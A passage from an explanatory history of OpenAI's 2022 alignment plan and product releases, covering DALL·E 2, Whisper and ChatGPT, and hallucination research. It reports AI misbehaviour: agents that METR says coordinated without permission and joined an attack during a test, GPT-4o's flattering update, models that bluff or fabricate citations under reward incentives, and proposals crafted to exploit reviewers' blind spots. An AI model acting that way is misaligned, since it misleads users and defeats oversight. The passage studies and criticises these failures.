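The second part was meant to address this. OpenAI's main method was recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone, and their judgments then train the next model. The critique model was one such assistant. Another summarized a book's chapters, so that people could judge a summary of the whole without reading the book. A third searched the web for quotations and links that people could use to check facts.

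OpenAI's reason for the third part was that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. Finding one would probably be very hard, so the company set itself the smaller goal of building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Human researchers would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it. This depends on the premise that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. OpenAI also argued that the system could be fairly narrow and would not need unrestricted internet access.

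The company acknowledged five limitations:

- The plan gave too little weight to robustness and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI was underinvested in both.
- AI assistants could amplify their own subtle biases and weaknesses when they help people evaluate other systems.
- If AI changed abruptly, lessons from models like InstructGPT might not apply to AGI.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with producing a good training signal.
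- The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without solving alignment first.

The last of these would undo the plan. OpenAI would need an aligned system to build the system that was supposed to solve alignment.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan. They argued that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own. But they disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they saw as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI.

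Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team and co-wrote the plan, defended it in December 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the opening of his essay, which gives five reasons for optimism. Three restate the plan: its goal is modest, evaluation is easier than generation, and researchers can make measurable improvements step by step. Leike also argued that language models would become capable enough to do useful alignment research, and he thought AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier, the likely path to AGI seemed to be agents that learn to win games and know little about human values, whereas language models learn much about them from text.

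Other critics doubted that an AI system could help with alignment without speeding up the rest of AI research at least as much. Alignment and capabilities research both involve writing code, training models and analysing experiments. By one critic's estimate, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. A tool that tripled everyone's output would leave that ratio unchanged and bring dangerous systems closer. Competition would also make it hard for a company to reserve its best research tool for safety.

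Leike had already conceded much of this in March 2022. He thought it plausible that a system very similar to an alignment assistant would speed up AI progress more than it would speed up alignment. But he also expected other AI research to be on its way to automation by then, in which case building the assistant would not change the overall pace. This responds to the charge that the plan makes matters worse, but it gives no reason to think alignment would keep up.

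Leike looked to work that would help alignment more than other research, such as clarifying the field's basic concepts. But conceptual work is also the hardest to judge, and Leike noted that alignment researchers largely disagree about which of it is real progress. The premise that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce is therefore weakest for the tasks that would most favour alignment over other research.

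Leike nevertheless continued to defend that premise, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He had earlier asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future model might look like. He also argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will struggle to adopt one from a human researcher too.

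This last argument is good, but it does not account for the effect of searching through so many ideas. The most convincing of a million proposals may be convincing because it exploits the reviewers' blind spots. Gao and colleagues measured a similar failure when they used an imperfect reward model to pick the best of many answers. Leike accepted part of the concern. He was less optimistic about philosophical questions, where an AI could write a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute, but he doubted that preventing the most serious failures would require answering many such questions.

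The critics and Leike also disagreed about how capable the assistant had to be. Some critics thought good alignment research requires the kind of flexible planning that would make an AI system dangerous. Leike replied that a much weaker system could still help. But a system that only helps leaves human researchers as the bottleneck, and the plan was supposed to remove that bottleneck. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay that builds on Leike's idea, sets the required ability at the level of top human experts. It argues that automation is worth trying because human researchers are slow and scarce, and a lot of safety work may have to happen quickly.

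### From Superalignment to automated research in 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a dedicated team, Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would first build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary from the time, called that commitment meaningful but found no reason to think the plan made the hard parts of alignment easier.

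OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His account supports the critics who doubted that a company racing its competitors would put alignment first. The team's end gives little evidence about whether the method works, because it came more than three years before the team's deadline.

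OpenAI has since made substantial progress on automating research. In September 2026, it described how AI was speeding up its own work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules.

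OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gave more detailed measurements. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI also tracked how researchers spent their time, how many lines of code changed and how many experiments they ran. These measurements support Leike's confidence that language models would become useful researchers, but they cover AI research in general, so they cannot show whether alignment is keeping up.

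The 2022 plan also treated language models as fairly safe research assistants because "out of the box, they aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue their own goals. OpenAI has since trained its models to work as agents. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that many of them had coordinated without permission and joined an attack on another company during a test.

Anthropic tested automated alignment research more directly in 2026. It ran nine AI agents in parallel, each starting from a different research direction, on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, much as a very capable AI system might have to learn from people who know less than it does. The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

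$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and $P_{\text{weak-to-strong}}$ is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels. If these were 60%, 80% and 75%, the strong model would have recovered three quarters of the gap.

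Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and trying out ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers need metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. OpenAI had expected evaluation to be the easier half of the work, which is more plausible for a problem with a numerical score, like this one, than for the many alignment problems without one.

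## The releases of DALL·E 2, Whisper and ChatGPT, April to November

Between April and November 2022, OpenAI released three systems in different ways. It gave people access to DALL·E 2, an image generator, in batches over almost six months. It published Whisper, a speech recogniser, for anyone to download and run. It opened ChatGPT as a free website with no waitlist. How OpenAI released each system largely determined what it could do about faults once people had found them.

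### How access to DALL·E 2 widened

DALL·E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, evaluators preferred it to the first DALL·E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption. Realistic pictures also make good forgeries, and OpenAI let people in slowly:

- April: a research preview, which began with about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users
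- May: up to 1,000 new people a week from the waitlist
- July: a paid beta, with invitations to 1 million people on the waitlist
- September: anyone could sign up
- November: developers could build DALL·E into their own products through the API

During the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, as Jang reported in May. By 20 July, when OpenAI published *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the system rejected uploaded photos of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. Users could now sell their pictures, including those from the preview. They got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could generate four images with each credit.

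OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) said the gradual release had made wider access possible, because months of real use had helped the company strengthen its filters. It gave no figures for the improvement. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. On 3 November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported that 3 million people were making 4 million images a day.

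### What OpenAI changed in DALL·E 2's training data

Filters on prompts and uploads can miss violent and sexual content, so OpenAI also tried to keep DALL·E 2 from learning to draw it. In a June post, the company explained how it had removed such images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train the model.

OpenAI started with a few hundred examples for each category and trained classifiers on them. People then labeled images the classifiers had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find what the classifiers missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labeled data, noted which bad images they often missed, and searched the full collection for similar ones. It set the final filters to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and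 most of those images did not violate any policy.

OpenAI checked the filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, while the filtered copy drew almost only men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

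The remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

The post illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 100 photos of each, a filter that removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. A model trained on them would draw too many cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. The formula also gives each dog twice the weight of a cat. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a dog's weight is $\frac{1}{2} \div \frac{1}{3} = 1.5$. A cat's is $\frac{1}{2} \div \frac{2}{3} = 0.75$.

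OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this. A very good one might learn the filter's exact rule, recognise the removed images and treat all the remaining ones alike, leaving the imbalance in place. The weak one picked up broad categories. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1%.

This undid the bias that filtering had added, but not the bias in the original pictures. In July OpenAI made a separate change for prompts that describe a person without naming a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It did not explain how the technique worked or how often users had said so before, so the share could still have been small. OpenAI's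 *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes loosening the broad filters and adding narrower ones for the next model, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

The June post also reported that earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced a training image exactly. When OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found a few hundred copies, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. One resembled a clock face that appeared repeatedly with the hands in different positions.

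Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. OpenAI instead sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, which found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test. Repeating this with five different clusterings found 97%. Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, yet evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the remaining images. When OpenAI ran the 50,000 prompts again, it found no copies, even after comparing each output with the whole training set. This is strong evidence against frequent copying, but it doesn't rule out rare cases, since zero in 50,000 is compatible with a true rate of around six in 100,000. The test also did not measure imitation of an artist's style.

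### Whisper and its invented sentences

OpenAI kept control of DALL·E 2, so it could change the filters for every user at once. It gave up that kind of control over Whisper on 21 September, when it published the model, including its weights, and the code to run it.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, about a third of it in languages other than English. Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is over time. The network's encoder processes the spectrogram, and its decoder writes the text a piece at a time. Special markers in the decoder's text specify whether to identify the language, transcribe the speech, translate it into English or add timestamps, so one model can do work that would otherwise need several.

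Whisper did not beat specialised models on LibriSpeech, a well-known test that those models had been tuned for. Across many other datasets, it made 50% fewer errors than those models without having been tuned for any of the datasets. The post presents this robustness as a reason for developers to add voice interfaces to more applications. It does not discuss misuse, and it refers readers to a paper and a model card for further details.

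A less obvious problem was that Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained wholly invented phrases or sentences. In 38% of those, or roughly 50 clips, the invented text was explicitly harmful, for example because it described violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

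Silence and noise cause Whisper the most trouble because the correct transcript is empty. In a test on audio without speech, its large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The invented text often consisted of stock phrases like those found in subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most common ones into a list that software can check transcripts against.

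Other researchers have changed the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% in text invented for non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) that Whisper's internal activity differs measurably when it is about to invent text. Adjusting that activity cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly reduced accuracy on speech. Their starting rate is more than twice the 40.3% above, so the figure depends heavily on which sounds are in the test.

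None of these repairs would have been possible through an API that returns only text. But because OpenAI had published the weights, it could not withdraw the faulty versions. Developers have also trained other models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, though these models do not always have the fault to the same degree. *Calm-Whisper* notes that Distil-Whisper is less prone than the original to inventing text on long recordings.

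### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. OpenAI (2022) says in the launch post that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data.

Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form, and fine-tuned the model on the result. To collect data for the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives, which trainers ranked. It then used the reward model to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

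Dialogue let users ask follow-up questions and let the model object to a question. When asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined what he would have made of the modern country. InstructGPT had also accepted a false premise in the question about eating socks. The post credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gives no figures or other test results, and one well-chosen example doesn't show how often ChatGPT avoided this mistake.

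OpenAI was more open in the post about ChatGPT's faults. ChatGPT could respond that it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking for clarification. It sometimes followed harmful instructions, and OpenAI expected the Moderation endpoint to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. ChatGPT was also wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed this to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and to over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had measured a month earlier.

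### Why false answers were hard to fix

First on the post's list were answers that sound plausible but are wrong. It gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

1. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
2. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.
3. Supervised training misled the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the trainer knows.

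The third is the least obvious. Suppose a trainer looks up an obscure person's birthday and writes it into a sample answer. If the language model never learned that date, the example may teach it to state a date confidently whenever someone asks for one.

Almost three years later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a more general explanation, which begins before any human feedback. They compared writing a correct answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. For a model that has only learned to predict text, they proved that

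$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here err is how often the model's answers are wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the same model, used as a classifier, misjudges answers when half are valid and half are random errors. The fraction is the number of valid answers to a question $c$, $V_c$, divided by the number of wrong ones, $E_c$. For a birthday it is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" are both valid. The last term, $\delta$, is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after this first stage of training.

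Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular one cannot tell the right date from the others. Its rate of misjudgment approaches 50%, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%. A related result uses facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the training data was true.

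Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

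$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain.

This changes how one reads the first two reasons from 2022. A source of truth is not enough, because a test with a perfect answer key still rewards bluffing if it charges nothing for errors. And the cost of caution may be modest. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the research, compared two of its models:

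| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. If one point were deducted for each error, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4. The table compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of caution.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that Nature published in April 2026, came closer to doing so. Each of four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the question included a one-point penalty for errors, the same procedure raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With larger stated penalties and without the procedure, all four models gave so many wrong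 answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that incentives are the main cause, arguing that language models lack any mechanism for detecting missing information. In its experiments, an external "Oracle" decided when the model could answer, and no false answers got through. This shows that a reliable outside check works, but it is weaker evidence against the incentive account because the Oracle supplied the missing knowledge as well as the permission to abstain.

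Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the effect of later training directly, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine and a dozen models with public weights. Models that had only learned to predict text fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, and models with further training did so at a rate of 56.7%. Asking for citations also sharply raised fabrication in the second group but not in the first. However, the increase was not greatest where fabrication was most tempting, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. The models with further training might also produce more citations on request, real or not, because they follow instructions better. Settling the question would require varying the reward during training.

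### The flattering update of April 2025

A model can also please the people who judge it by flattering them, without being right. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model agree with users too readily. The model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

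OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users were now rewarding answers that felt supportive, whereas trainers in 2022 had rewarded answers that looked thorough.

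The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add such a test, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

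The 2022 launch post presented public use as a way to discover problems. The GPT-4o episode supports that, since OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days of release and could replace the model for everyone, which it could not have done with Whisper. But the episode also supports listening to testers before release, because even a brief mistake reached many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week by then.

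### Accounts of the launch

OpenAI seems to have expected a much smaller audience. Its staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, which relies on hearsay for this point, the team was quite surprised.

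Hao and Warzel also reported that OpenAI hastened the release because its leaders had heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was working on a chatbot. OpenAI could have hurried to beat a competitor and still expected few people to notice the product. However, the report of the rumour relies on what insiders told reporters. In its post, OpenAI gave only the wish for feedback as its reason.

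The board apparently had no part in the decision. Helen Toner, a member at the time, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their account explains why managers might have thought the launch too minor to mention, but it does not contradict Toner.

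OpenAI seems to have misjudged the effect of offering ChatGPT on a free web page. It had focused its caution on releasing the model itself, and developers already had access to similar models. But anyone could use the page, without the waitlist that had slowed DALL·E 2's release, and this changed who used the technology and what they used it for.

More than a million people used ChatGPT within a few days, according to the essay in Communications of the ACM, and the World Economic Forum (2022) gave the same figure in December. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The company's latest figure is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed it from Bloomberg on 3 December 2026.
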